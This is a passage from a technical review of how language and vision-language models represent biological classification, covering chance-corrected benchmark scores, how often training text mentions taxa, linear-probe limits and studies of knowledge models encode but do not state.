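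The correct answers also differ in how often they appear in text. "Mammalia" appears in far more texts than the name of a typical beetle family, so a model may fail at a lower rank because the answer hardly ever appeared in its training data.

### Correcting for chance

The chance correction introduced earlier has a simple interpretation. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guesses the rest, with a probability *c* of guessing correctly. Its accuracy is then

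*a* = *k* + (1 − *k*)*c*,

which gives

*k* = (*a* − *c*) / (1 − *c*).

The corrected score, *k*, estimates the share of questions that the model answers correctly without guessing, assuming that it guesses at random on all the others.

*How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (Rayeed, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 open models on photographs from ten groups of organisms, asking for the taxon at each rank without offering options. It is a good example because it used the same collection of images at every rank and published a baseline for each. The test uses images, so it also measures whether a model can recognise the organism. A model that knows the family of every beetle would still fail if it couldn't tell which beetle was in the photograph.

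The baseline is the score from always naming the most common taxon. Half of the images show chordates, so the baseline at phylum is 0.500, and the corrected score is (0.725 − 0.500) / (1 − 0.500) = 0.450. At class, the corrected score is (0.545 − 0.100) / (1 − 0.100) = 0.494.

| Rank | Average accuracy | Baseline | Corrected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phylum | 0.725 | 0.500 | 0.450 |
| Class | 0.545 | 0.100 | 0.494 |
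| Order | 0.541 | 0.111 | 0.484 |
| Family | 0.382 | 0.060 | 0.343 |
| Genus | 0.247 | 0.035 | 0.220 |

When scores are corrected for guessing, accuracy is slightly higher for class than for phylum, although the raw scores are much higher for phylum. Accuracy for order is almost the same as for class, but the comparison is imperfect because the order questions leave out reptiles. The source database had moved Squamata, the lizards and snakes, from order to class and left their order blank. Accuracy still declines from order to genus after correction, so a lower chance of guessing correctly cannot explain the decline.

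The reversal between phylum and class depends on the baseline. A model benefits from always answering "Chordata" only if it has information that chordates are common in the test, or happens to be biased toward that answer. These models were not given the phylum frequencies, and three of them scored below 0.500. If blind guesses would rarely have been right, the corrected score at phylum would be close to the raw 0.725, and phylum would be easier than class. The largest taxon's share is a suitable baseline for a trained probe, because the probe learns from its training labels which taxon is largest.

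The correction also assumes that the model cannot narrow down the options. GPT-4's accuracy of 0.701 on TaxoGlimpse's multiple-choice questions gives *k* = 0.60 if it guesses among all four options. If it can always rule out two of them, for instance from the endings of the names, *c* rises to 0.5 and *k* falls to 0.40. This uncertainty about how much the model knows may differ between ranks.

Accuracy also depends heavily on whether the model sees answer options. When Rayeed and colleagues asked for the common names of the organisms, the models averaged 3.9 per cent correct without options and 64.5 per cent with four, or 53 per cent after correction for guessing. The researchers conclude that the models recognise names they cannot recall, though ruling out unlikely options could also explain some of the gap. A multiple-choice score at one rank therefore cannot be compared with an open-answer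 score at another.

The accuracy of BioCLIP-2, a specialist image model, fell less steeply on the same images, from 0.874 at class to 0.691 at genus. The photographs must therefore contain more information about the lower ranks than the general models used. However, BioCLIP-2 had an advantage because its training data included the collection the test images came from and it chose from a fixed list of taxa.

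### When a correct genus guarantees a correct family

Every genus in the NCBI tree belongs to at most one family, so a researcher can look up the family from the genus a model predicts. If the model correctly places the tiger in *Panthera*, the lookup gives Felidae. If it mistakes the tiger for a species of *Felis*, the lookup still gives Felidae, so the family can be right even when the genus is wrong. A correct genus always gives the correct family, so family accuracy measured this way can't be lower than genus accuracy.

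*FishNet++* (2025), a benchmark of fish photographs, checks whether the species a model predicts belongs to the correct genus and family. For frequently photographed species, GPT-4o's predictions fell in the right family 53.6 per cent of the time. Accuracy increased from species to genus and from genus to family, but it could not have decreased under this method, because a correct species prediction is also correct at the higher ranks. Only the size of the increase is informative, since it shows how often a wrong prediction was at least a near relative.

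The guarantee does not hold if the model gives the genus and the family as separate answers. In the BioSpark test, GPT-4 named 89 genera correctly but only 85 families, so for at least four organisms it gave the right genus and the wrong family. If Kang and colleagues had looked up the family from GPT-4's genus, its accuracy at family would have been at least 98.9 per cent instead of 94.4, with no change in the model.

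The lookup must use the same release of the tree as the scoring. It should also start from the taxon's NCBI number, because a name such as *Morus* can lead to either a bird family or a plant family.

The same reasoning gives a check on linear probes. For test species whose genera are in the training set, a researcher can convert the genus probe's predictions into families and compare them with the family probe's predictions. If the converted predictions are more accurate, the activations contain enough information to find the family using the tree, but the family probe has failed to extract it. The check does not work for held-out genera, which the genus probe cannot predict, so any evidence that the activations group such a genus with its family must come from the family probe.

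## Rare taxa and how often the training text mentions them

Accuracy tends to fall from class to genus, and so does the amount of text about each taxon. The drop in accuracy might therefore come from rarity and have little to do with depth in the tree. Testing this requires an estimate of how often the model's training text mentions each taxon.

### Rarity in text and rarity in nature

A taxon is rare in text if a model's training data seldom mentions it under any of its names. This is separate from how rare the taxon is in nature and how many species it contains. Only a few thousand tigers live in the wild, but they appear in many books, while a soil mite species with billions of living individuals may appear in two or three papers. The red panda's family has one living species and is well known, but few people could name any of the 60,000 species of rove beetle.

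Benchmarks define "rare" in different ways. *BioCLIP* (2023), which describes an image model for biology, includes a "Rare Species" test of species that are rare in the conservation sense. The researchers removed these species from the model's biological training images, so the test measures performance on unseen species. A text model's training text might still contain a great deal about some of them. *FishNet++* calls a fish rare if the dataset has only one or two photographs of it. The paper's explanation is that photographers tend to miss fish that have little commercial value, live in poorly studied regions or stay at hard-to-reach depths. People probably write less about such fish too, but a photograph count is only indirect evidence of that.

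### Ways to count mentions

| Measure | What it captures | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Name counts in an open training corpus | How often the model met each name | Synonyms and common names left off the list; other meanings of a name; models with closed data |
| Counts of species and family together | Text that could teach the link | Paraphrases such as "a kind of cat"; passages that name both without connecting them |
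| Wikipedia coverage | Whether a public summary exists | All other text; facts the article omits |
| Search hits | Rough public familiarity | Differences between today's web and the training data; other names and meanings |

The most direct way to measure how often training text mentions a taxon is to count its name. For *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) searched for about 10,000 terms in Dolma, the open corpus of roughly two trillion tokens behind the OLMo models. The search took about a day on 900 processors, so counting the names of several thousand species is feasible.

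Compiling the list of names is harder because a species can have several. *Puma concolor* also appears in text as the puma, the cougar, the mountain lion and, in older works, *Felis concolor*. Counting only the current Latin name misses all of these, and counting "puma" also picks up mentions of the sports shoe brand. *FishNet++* corrected 266 outdated species names in an earlier dataset of about 17,000 fish.

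Adding up the counts for all of a taxon's names can also mislead, because a model may not connect the names. Qwen2.5-VL translated correctly between common and scientific names for only 3.6 per cent of 35,133 fish species, compared with 40.0 per cent of a well-known set of 200 birds. *BioTrove* (2024) reports that image models trained on web data generally do better with common names, while those trained on specialist data generally do better with scientific names. A researcher should therefore keep a separate count for each name and give most weight to the name used in the prompt.

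A count of passages that mention both the species and its family is closer to the fact itself, but it can still mostly reflect fame. In *CLADE*, a study of how language models use vague source texts, Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026) tried to pick the right disease for a drug from a list of related diseases. Choosing the disease that appeared with the drug in the most PubMed records was right for 35.9 per cent of facts. Dividing each count by the total number of records about the disease lowered accuracy to 25.4 per cent. Choosing the most-studied disease, whatever the drug, was right 46.8 per cent of the time. Joint counts for a beetle and its family may likewise reflect the family's fame more than the link between them, so reporting the separate counts too would be prudent.

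A Wikipedia article on a species may omit a given fact. The same study checked 23,694 recorded interactions between species, such as which plant a caterpillar eats, against the articles on 5,425 species. The article named the other species in 3.9 per cent of cases, only its genus or family in 7.1 per cent, and neither in 89.1 per cent. Articles cover classification much better, because most species articles have a box that lists the lineage. But the researchers removed these boxes when they cleaned the text, and a developer who cleaned training data the same way would remove much of the taxonomy.

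Sun and colleagues used search hits for TaxoGlimpse. These are easy to collect, but they reflect today's web, while models are trained on a filtered copy of an older one. When the training data is closed, a specialist archive is another substitute. *From Memorization to Generalization* (2025), a study of biomedical terms, used counts from the PubMed Central archive of papers for this reason. For taxonomy, counts from that archive would exaggerate the prominence of mice, fruit flies and disease-causing bacteria.

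### Frequency thresholds for linear structure

Merullo and colleagues provide the best evidence that frequency affects how a model represents a fact, not just whether it answers correctly. They studied relations such as the one between a country and its largest city. For each relation, they used eight examples to estimate a linear map from the subject's activation to the object's, as in Linear Hierarchical Encoding.

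The researchers judged each map mainly by its causality, the share of edits that succeed in changing the model's answer. For example, the model normally completes "Miles Davis plays the" with "trumpet". The researchers used the inverse of the map to edit the activation for Miles Davis, and the edit succeeded if the model then answered "guitar". They treated a relation with a causality above 0.9 as almost perfectly linear.

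They measured exposure by counting the training sequences that contained both the subject and the object. They repeated the analysis at eight points in the training of two OLMo models, after 41 billion to 2 trillion tokens. For GPT-J, an older open model with 6 billion parameters, they lacked the exact training sequences, so they counted whole documents in its corpus, the Pile. A comparison on OLMo's data suggests that counting documents gives slightly higher numbers.

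In the OLMo models, the correlation between a relation's average joint count and its causality was 0.82. It was only 0.66 for counts of the subject alone and 0.59 for the object alone. Above a certain joint count, causality was high at every stage of training:

| Model | Corpus | Average joint count per pair |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | Dolma | About 1,000 |
| GPT-J 6B | The Pile | About 2,000 |
| OLMo 1B | Dolma | About 4,000 |

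Each of these thresholds is empirical: it is the count above which the average causality of the relations exceeded 0.9, so a different cut-off would give a different threshold. The smallest model needed the most exposure, but three models are too few to establish that size is the reason.

A relation can also be linear below the threshold. The abstract describes the pattern as consistent "but not exclusively" so, which makes the paper's conclusion that lower frequencies will not yield linear maps too strong. A model can recall rare facts without this particular linear form. OLMo 7B named the right constellation for 84 per cent of stars, although star and constellation appeared together only about 21 times on average and the map's causality was 44 per cent.

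The evidence is correlational, and Merullo and colleagues make no causal claim. They did not retrain a model with some facts made more or less common, because of the cost. Frequent relations could differ from rare ones in other ways, such as the number of possible answers.

In an older result, frequency appears to matter less. *Constructing Taxonomies from Pretrained Language Models* (2020) counted WordNet terms in the training corpus of BERT, an early Google model, and found that performance was not much worse on links involving absent terms. However, fewer than 3 per cent of the terms were absent, and the wording of a compound term often reveals its parent, so a model could guess that a "bull mastiff" is a kind of mastiff without having seen the term before.

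#### Applying the thresholds to taxa

The factual relations that Merullo and colleagues discuss concern countries, companies, people, landmarks and stars, and none links an organism to its taxon. The relation closest to biology is the outside colour of fruit, one of eight commonsense relations in an appendix. Across those eight, the correlation between joint count and causality was only 0.42, and the researchers warn that joint counts may not track such facts well. The figure of 1,000 is therefore at best a rough guide for taxonomy.

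It would also be easy to misapply. The threshold refers to the average over a whole relation, and in taxonomy a few famous species can dominate that average. Suppose 1 per cent of species appear with their family 100,000 times each and the rest appear with it twice. The average is

0.01 × 100,000 + 0.99 × 2 ≈ 1,002,

so the relation passes, although the model has hardly seen 99 per cent of its pairs.

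The step from species to genus needs special treatment because every mention of *Panthera tigris* also mentions *Panthera*. The joint count is therefore at least as high as the count of the Latin name, even if no text explains that the tiger belongs to a genus. Counting only passages that mention "tiger" and use *Panthera* outside a species name would avoid this.

Most species in the NCBI database cannot come near 1,000 joint mentions. Reaching that number for all 2,069,560 species would take about 2.1 billion mentions, or one for every 970 tokens in Dolma, and most of Dolma has nothing to do with taxonomy. But the thresholds apply to a map that must work for a whole relation and change the model's answers. A linear probe only has to separate the taxa, which may take much less exposure.

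### The Red List evaluation

Uryu's 2025 study of five models allows a comparison between classification and other knowledge about the same organisms. It covers the 21,955 species assessed for the Red List in 2022 and 2023, so its sample does not represent the Red List as a whole. Only 224 of the species are fungi.

On classification, the models scored only about eight percentage points higher for vertebrates than for fungi. The gaps were much larger on conservation questions. On listing the countries where a species lives, the models scored 53.5 per cent for vertebrates and 16.7 per cent for fungi. On the category of extinction risk, they scored 35 per cent for vertebrates and 19.3 per cent for plants. Averaged over all the tasks, they scored 62.3 per cent for vertebrates and 45.8 per cent for fungi.

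One likely reason is that related species share a family but not a range or a level of extinction risk. A model that has read about a few species of a mushroom genus can work out the family of another species in that genus, but it needs text about that species to know where it grows. Rarity would then harm classification less than it harms most other knowledge. The multiple-choice format of the classification questions probably contributed too. On extinction risk, the overall average of 27.2 per cent was below the 32.2 per cent that a model would score by always giving the most common category, although the paper describes it as above that baseline.

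Uryu attributes the gaps between groups to uneven documentation, but did not count mentions of any species. Among vertebrates, amphibians had the highest classification accuracy, at 97.1 per cent, and birds the lowest, at 93.9, although people write far more about birds. Differences in taxonomy might explain this. Living amphibians have only three orders, so a model that identifies an animal as a frog has also identified its order. Birds have dozens of orders, and taxonomists have revised many of their families.

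### Species questions without a source page

In their study of vague source texts, Rayeed and colleagues also tested how much three open models (Qwen2.5-7B, OLMo 2 7B and Granite 3.1 8B) knew about particular species. In a typical question, the model had to choose which of five species a certain butterfly feeds on, or answer "Not enough information to tell". In most cases, all five species came from the same genus or family.

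Without a source page, the three models chose that last option for about 93, 63 and 76 per cent of the 833 questions in the main analysis. OLMo 2 chose it least often, and when it picked a species instead, it was right about 37 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. So the models had learned some of these facts, but not many.

The models could not see the Wikipedia article about the first species, but each was correct more than twice as often when that article named the second species as when it named neither the second species nor its genus or family. OLMo 2 was correct 20.8 per cent of the time when the article named the second species and 8.5 per cent when it named none of the three. The facts in those articles may also be better known in general, so the advantage may not come from Wikipedia itself.

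These results concern feeding, parasitism and pollination, and a model could fail on all three topics but still identify the butterfly's family. Declining to answer also does not always mean that a model lacks the information. Qwen2.5-7B declined to answer 40.1 per cent of the questions even when it was given a page that named the answer.

### How rank and rarity become entangled

In their photograph benchmark, Rayeed and colleagues measured the exposure of a taxon *t* by the number of catalogue images *c*(*t*) whose lineage includes it. They used the scale

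*x*(*t*) = log₁₀(*c*(*t*) + 1),

because the counts run from a handful for the rarest species to between 100,000 and a million for the most photographed. On this scale, going from 10 to 100 images counts about as much as going from 10,000 to 100,000. They then divided taxa into three equal groups by exposure.

An image of a tiger counts towards *Panthera*, Felidae, Carnivora and Mammalia, so a taxon's count is always at least as high as that of any taxon inside it. The researchers point out that rare and common phyla can't be compared among birds, for example, because every bird belongs to the phylum Chordata.

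Name counts follow a different pattern, since "tiger" almost certainly appears in more texts than "Felidae". A lower taxon can therefore be more familiar to a text model than a higher one. Researchers can use this to separate rank from rarity if they count only each taxon's own name, without adding mentions of its species to a family's total.

*FishNet++* suggests what happens when rarity and rank vary together, although it uses photographs. The table gives the percentage of images for which each model predicted the correct species, or at least a species in the correct genus or family.

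| Model and type of fish | Species | Genus | Family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, frequent | 17.9 | 34.2 | 53.6 |
| GPT-4o, rare | 1.2 | 14.1 | 37.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, frequent | 6.2 | 18.2 | 30.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, rare | 0.2 | 5.1 | 14.3 |

GPT-4o was about 15 times as accurate on frequent fish as on rare ones at species level, but only 1.4 times as accurate at family level. A rare fish often belongs to a family with well-known members, so the family itself may not be rare. Poor photographs are unlikely to be the main cause of the gap, because Qwen2.5-VL located rare fish in the pictures at least as reliably as frequent ones.

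### Crossing frequency bands with ranks

A test for text models could use OLMo, whose training data is open. For each organism, the researcher would count how often its name appears in the same sequence as the name of its class, and do the same for its order, family and genus. Each organism contributes four pairs, which may fall into different frequency bands. The tiger's pair with Mammalia might be in the top band, and its pair with *Panthera* in a lower one.

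The invented figures below show the pattern we would expect if frequency explained everything. Each cell gives the probe's accuracy and, in brackets, the share of that rank's pairs that fall in that cell.

| Times organism and taxon appear together | Class | Order | Family | Genus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 or more | 0.90 (75%) | 0.90 (60%) | 0.90 (30%) | 0.90 (10%) |
| 30 to 999 | 0.60 (20%) | 0.60 (30%) | 0.60 (40%) | 0.60 (30%) |
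| Fewer than 30 | 0.30 (5%) | 0.30 (10%) | 0.30 (30%) | 0.30 (60%) |
| Average over all pairs | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.45 |

Average accuracy falls steeply from class to genus, but rank has no effect within any band. The whole decline occurs because the lower ranks have a larger share of rare pairs, which have lower accuracy at every rank.

Since bands are coarse, the researcher could also fit the model

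log[*p* / (1 − *p*)] = *α* + *β* log₁₀(*n* + 1) + *γ*ᵣ,

where *p* is the probability of a correct prediction, *n* the joint count and *γ*ᵣ an adjustment for rank *r*. If frequency explains everything, *β* is positive and the four values of *γ*ᵣ are equal.

The probes must be equally hard to train for this to work. Each rank should have the same number of taxa, say 50, with the same number of training species in each. The probe's training set also needs to include other organisms from every test taxon. For the comparison between family and genus, the prompts should use common names, because a species' Latin name includes its genus.

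Equal joint counts still don't guarantee equal evidence. An obscure beetle may appear with "Insecta" as rarely as with the name of its family, but the training text covers many other insects, and the model can infer the class from them. This would favour the higher rank even if depth made no difference. The researcher should therefore also match the taxa by how often their own names appear.

The most informative cases would be well-known taxa of low rank and obscure taxa of high rank. Felidae is a family that most zoology books mention, while Monoplacophora is a class of small, mostly deep-sea molluscs that few people have heard of. If frequency alone determines how well a probe works, it should identify unseen members of Felidae more easily than unseen members of Monoplacophora, despite the lower rank. The test needs many famous families and many obscure classes and orders, because a single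 pair may differ in other ways, such as how closely the members of each group resemble each other in text.

Earlier versions of OLMo would provide a further check. Between 41 billion and 2 trillion tokens of training, the joint count of a typical pair should grow almost fiftyfold, so a researcher could follow the same organism and taxon through several bands. This would show whether the tiger's order and family become decodable at the same count. Because the model also improves in general during training, each comparison should include other pairs at the same stage whose counts are still low.

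## Telling missing knowledge from a limit of the representation

Suppose a linear probe for family classifies an obscure rove beetle as a ground beetle. The language model may have learned nothing about this beetle (a coverage limit). It may encode the family in a form that a linear probe cannot read (a representation limit). Or the probe may have been trained on too few rove beetles (a probe limit). All three become more likely lower in the tree, where taxa are more obscure, more numerous and have fewer members, so a fall in accuracy from class to genus is not enough to identify the cause.

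### Three arguments about one error

The argument for a coverage limit has three premises:

1. The training text says little or nothing about the beetle.
2. The model could not infer the family from the beetle's name or from text about its relatives.
3. No probe can recover what the model never learned.

The claim about inference is the hardest to establish, because a model can often place a species using training text about the rest of its genus. If the species itself rarely appears in the training text, that is therefore only weak evidence that the model lacks the knowledge to place it, unless the genus is obscure too.

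A representation limit requires a different set of premises:

1. The model reliably gives the right family when asked.
2. The probe had enough training examples and used a suitable layer and token.
3. It still fails on unseen organisms.

Even if all three hold, the conclusion applies only to the activations the researcher probed. A model might not compute a beetle's family until it is needed to predict the next token. The family would then be missing from the activation at the end of the beetle's name but present in the activation after "belongs to the family". A researcher should probe both before concluding that the model has no linear representation.

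A probe may fail to separate taxa because of its own limits. A suitable direction may exist in the model, but the probe must estimate it from examples, and the error in that estimate may be large compared with the distance between taxa. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) notes the general criticism that probing results depend on the amount of data as well as on what the model encodes.

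Suppose the average activations of two families are a distance *δ* apart, and organisms within each family vary with a standard deviation of 1 in each of *d* directions. The probe estimates each average from *n* organisms and assigns a new organism to the nearer one. Its accuracy is approximately

Φ(*δ*² / (2√(*δ*² + 2*d*/*n*))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With *δ* = 4, a probe that knew the true averages would be right 97.7 per cent of the time.

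| Training organisms per family | Accuracy with variation in 200 directions | Accuracy with variation in 4,096 directions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71% | 55% |
| 10 | 86% | 61% |
| 50 | 95% | 72% |
| 500 | 97% | 92% |

The direction is equally good in every row. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so the true figures probably lie between the two columns. A better method than averaging could improve on them. But with only two or three species per genus, as in Tan and colleagues' plant data, even a perfectly linear representation could look poor.

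### Predictions that separate the explanations

| Test | Coverage limit | Representation limit | Probe limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the model directly | Wrong in every phrasing | Right | Right |
| Train a non-linear probe | Still fails on unseen organisms | Succeeds if the taxon has a non-linear form | Little gain, or a loss, because there is more to fit |
| Match frequency across ranks | Most of the gap between ranks closes | Gap remains | Gap remains unless the number of examples is matched too |
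| Add labelled examples | No gain beyond what spelling provides | Accuracy soon levels off | Accuracy keeps rising |
| State the lineage in the prompt | Answers change from wrong to right | Answers stay right | Answers stay right |

No single row of the table is enough to identify the cause of low accuracy. Asking the model a direct question cannot distinguish a representation limit from a probe limit. Adding examples also cannot distinguish a representation limit from a coverage limit, because accuracy stays low under both.

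*Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that a non-linear probe may succeed by computing the taxon from incidental features, so its success needs particularly careful interpretation. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) trained 1,272 non-linear probes and argues that, without a control task, most cases where a probe learned its training items would be mistaken for evidence of what the model encodes.

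Models do seem to encode some information in a form that linear probes cannot fully read. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) predicted from activations whether a model would solve a problem. For one OpenAI model with long reasoning, a non-linear probe scored 0.76 and a linear one 0.64, where 0.5 is chance. The two kinds of probe performed about equally in most other settings. Hewitt and Liang also found non-linear probes more accurate at identifying which words in a sentence depend on each other. That task is closer to recovering a tree than part-of-speech labelling is.

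Adding the lineage to the prompt mainly tests whether the question format causes errors. If the prompt states that a beetle belongs to Staphylinidae and the model still gives another family, its error without the lineage may not have come from missing knowledge. A probe that succeeds with this prompt may only be reading the family name copied from it, so its score should not count as recovering knowledge the model already had.

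### Two cases where the obvious diagnosis fails

Sakata and colleagues' method placed the dolphin with the fish. A gap in the model's knowledge (a coverage limit) is unlikely to be the cause, because they had already discarded the pairs that the model answered incorrectly. A probe limit is plausible because they estimated each map from only eight pairs. They could test this by repeating the estimate with 16 and then 32 pairs. If dolphins, porpoises and manatees moved to the mammals, eight pairs were too few. If all three stayed with the fish, the direction for mammals probably includes something about life on land, which would be a representation limit.

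The reverse problem occurs when a probe is right about an organism that the model has never encountered. A probe can place a *Streptomyces* strain with no formal species name in Streptomycetaceae from the genus name alone, and the model can answer a direct question in the same way. This success is evidence only that the model knows the genus. If a researcher counts such entries as known organisms, rare organisms will seem easy to classify, and real gaps in the model's knowledge will be harder to detect. To test whether the model knows the strain itself, a researcher could ask a question whose answer can't be inferred from the name, such as where the strain was found.

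### Facts that a probe finds and the model does not state

Asking a model directly for the family assumes that it will give the right answer if it has learned the family. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. It used three open models, a Llama, a Mistral and a Gemma, with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

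For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from the model and added the correct one if it was missing. They then scored every answer in two ways. The external scores used only the model's output probabilities, including the probability it gave to "True" when asked whether an answer was correct. The internal score came from a linear classifier trained on the model's activations to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. They measured knowledge as *K*, the share of correct-incorrect pairs in which the correct answer scored higher.

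The internal score was higher than the best external score for every model and relation, by a relative average of 40 per cent. The gap was 57 per cent for Gemma and 14 per cent for Llama. In 7.2 per cent of questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, although the model never produced a correct answer in 1,000 attempts and gave the reference answer a probability below 1 per cent. The paper's introduction gives this figure as 9 per cent and doesn't mention the condition on probability.

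One question was who makes the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo Buses" almost none. The classifier still ranked both correct answers, "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo", above all the wrong ones. An organism whose genus name also belongs to a plant could cause the same kind of error.

These results do not transfer directly to a taxon probe, which receives only the organism's name. The classifier received the question together with a proposed answer, so it tested whether the model's activations distinguish right answers from wrong ones. They might distinguish the right family from a wrong one when it appears in the prompt, even if the activation for the name alone does not encode the family. The classifier was also trained on labelled examples, while the output scores were used without such training. A small classifier trained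 on the output scores would be a fairer comparison.

#### A bad threshold

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) argue in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* that much supposedly hidden knowledge is already in the output. They asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. The model answered "yes" every time, and half of the conclusions did follow, so its accuracy was 50 per cent.

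On kinds of argument it had not been trained on, a linear probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with a score of 0.964, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The difference between the model's own scores for "yes" and "no" separated them with a score of 0.887. Valid conclusions tended to get a stronger "yes", but invalid ones also scored higher for "yes" than for "no". Moving the threshold between the two answers raised accuracy to 81.0 per cent. In the 8-billion-parameter version, the probe was barely better than the output scores (0.989 against 0.980).

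This doesn't explain the gap that Gekhman and colleagues found. Their measure compares answers to the same question, and moving a threshold doesn't change the order of those answers. They also compared the classifier with the best output score they had. Their task is closer to taxonomy too, because the model has to recall a fact rather than being given the premises in the prompt.

The threshold problem does apply to yes-no questions such as those in TaxoGlimpse. A model that accepts every proposed parent may still score "yes" much higher for true parents than for false ones, so researchers should record the scores as well as the answers. They should also avoid using arbitrary letters to label the options. Villuri and colleagues found that with letter labels and the options in one order, a 4-billion-parameter model almost always ranked invalid conclusions above valid ones.

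In their controls, a probe given the conclusion without its premises still scored 0.817, so some of the original result came from how plausible the conclusion sounded. A taxonomic version should also run the classifier on the family name without the organism. If the classifier still does well, it has partly learned which families are common answers.

#### Rare facts that need the right prompt

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) looked for knowledge that models have but don't state, without reading activations. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model, given the passage leading up to it, could usually supply it by completing the sentence or answering a question. They counted it as known only if the model could usually answer four separate questions about it, two in each direction.

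GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts but could not directly recall about a quarter to a third of them. Rarity affected recall much more than encoding:

| Gemini 3 Pro | Facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages | Facts from the least-viewed fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Encoded | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Recalled directly, if encoded | 84.6% | 63.3% |

When models reasoned before answering, they recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the encoded facts that they had failed to recall directly. A wrong answer about a rare beetle's family is therefore weak evidence that the training text lacked the correct one. But the study took its facts from Wikipedia, including unpopular pages, and many species in the NCBI database have no Wikipedia page. The smallest model in the study, Gemma 3 1B, failed to encode 85 per cent of even the Wikipedia facts, compared with 23 per cent for the 27B version.

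*LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern by counting how often named entities appeared in OLMo 2's training data and testing the models with four-option questions about them. On entities that appeared exactly once, the 7B model was right 53.6 per cent of the time and the 32B model 68.2 per cent, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing. For frequent entities, the figures were 86.5 and 92.2 per cent.

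They also report that a linear probe scored 84.3 per cent on the rare entities in the 7B model, and conclude that the model encodes rare facts it fails to express. That conclusion is too strong, because the probe predicted whether the model's answer was correct. It could succeed by detecting when the model was guessing, even if the model did not encode the right answer. They warn that the absolute values of their measures are not comparable.

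*Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) offers a more direct method. It trains one probe to predict the true answer and another to predict the answer the model will choose. For taxonomy, the most interesting organisms would be those the model assigns to the wrong family when the first probe gives the correct family and the second predicts the model's mistake. Their activations would contain both the correct family and the model's wrong answer.

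### Testing only what the model answers correctly

Testing only pairs that the model answers correctly, as Sakata and colleagues did, removes much of the coverage limit, but some lucky guesses pass too. If *k* is again the share of answers the model knows and *c* the chance of a correct guess, the share of guesses among the retained items is

(1 − *k*)*c* / (*k* + (1 − *k*)*c*).

| Share the model knows | Guesses among retained items, one four-option question | Guesses among retained items, three questions |
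|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 20% | 1.5% |
| 20% | 50% | 5.9% |

If a model has learned the class of 90 per cent of items but the genus of only 20 per cent, filtering with one question per item leaves few correct guesses in the sample at class rank, but at genus rank they make up half of it. A probe that recovered everything the model had learned would then score about 97 per cent for class and little more than 50 per cent for genus, and the filter would have created most of that difference.

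Asking three questions helps only if the model's guesses are independent. A model that picks a beetle family because of the name's ending will make the same choice each time. Ye and colleagues asked OLMo 2 models about events after their training had ended, and kept only questions that the models always got wrong without options. Given four options, the 7B model still answered about 33 per cent correctly and the 32B model about 44 per cent. Models can therefore score above chance on multiple choice without knowing the fact, so open questions are a better filter.

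A strict filter removes too much, including facts that a model has learned but cannot readily recall. According to the figures for Gemini 3 Pro, these are disproportionately rare facts. The remaining organisms will be unusually well known compared with others of their rank, so the result may not apply to less familiar ones.

Keeping only the organisms the model classifies correctly also leaves the probe with even fewer training examples. If the model answers correctly for half of the 13 or so species in an average eukaryotic genus, and the researcher reserves a fifth of those for testing, about five remain for training. The probe's errors on the retained organisms could then come from the small training set, so they aren't enough to show a limit of the representation. Gekhman and colleagues had good reason to train mostly on facts the model knew, since labels for unknown facts would have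 taught the classifier little about correctness. But a taxonomic study that does the same should report how many examples remain for each taxon.

### Invented taxonomies in Pythia and OLMo 2

With real organisms, nobody can be sure what a model would have learned from different text. Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Latent Taxonomies* by inventing the organisms. They arranged eight entities with made-up names in a tree with three levels of two-way splits, then added sentences about them to the training of existing models. The models came from two open families, Pythia (70 million to 2.8 billion parameters) and OLMo 2 (1 and 7 billion).

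The sentences never named a category. They only linked an entity to a property, both in made-up words, as in "bisder gruffles deakly". Every group of entities, including the whole set of eight, had two properties of its own that all its members shared. Two entities in the same lowest-level group therefore shared six properties, pairs whose smallest common group was one level higher shared four, and all other pairs shared two.

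Training continued for 10,000 steps, and in the first 5,000, each batch contained 28 ordinary text sequences and four about the invented entities. To see whether the model used the groups, the researchers gave one entity an extra property and never mentioned it for its closest relative. They gave each of the six more distant entities a different extra property. They then measured

log *p*(relative's property | entity) − average log *p*(distant entities' properties | entity).

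A positive value means that the model extends a new property to close relatives more readily than to distant ones.

#### The tree in the activations

The value became positive in both models shown in the main experiment, Pythia 160M and OLMo 2 1B. When the researchers removed the shared properties from training but kept the entities and their extra properties, the difference between close and distant entities disappeared. The model had therefore needed the shared properties to form the groups.

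The researchers also compared the angles between activation vectors taken at the last token of each entity's name, in layer 8 of both models. Two entities had more similar vectors when they shared a deeper group in the tree. A clustering method recovered the tree perfectly for OLMo 2 1B and almost perfectly for Pythia 160M. It did not recover the tree from either model before the invented text was added.

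The method joins all clusters in pairs at each round, so it always produces a balanced binary tree, the same shape as the true tree. Eight entities can form 8!/2⁷ = 315 such trees, so a perfect match by luck is unlikely, but far fewer trees are possible than if the method also had to find the shape. The published trees come from a single run, although the similarity averages come from three.

This is not a linear-probe test. Such a test would mean little with only eight entities, because a linear probe can fit almost any labelling of so few points.

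#### Forgetting, conflicting groups and model size

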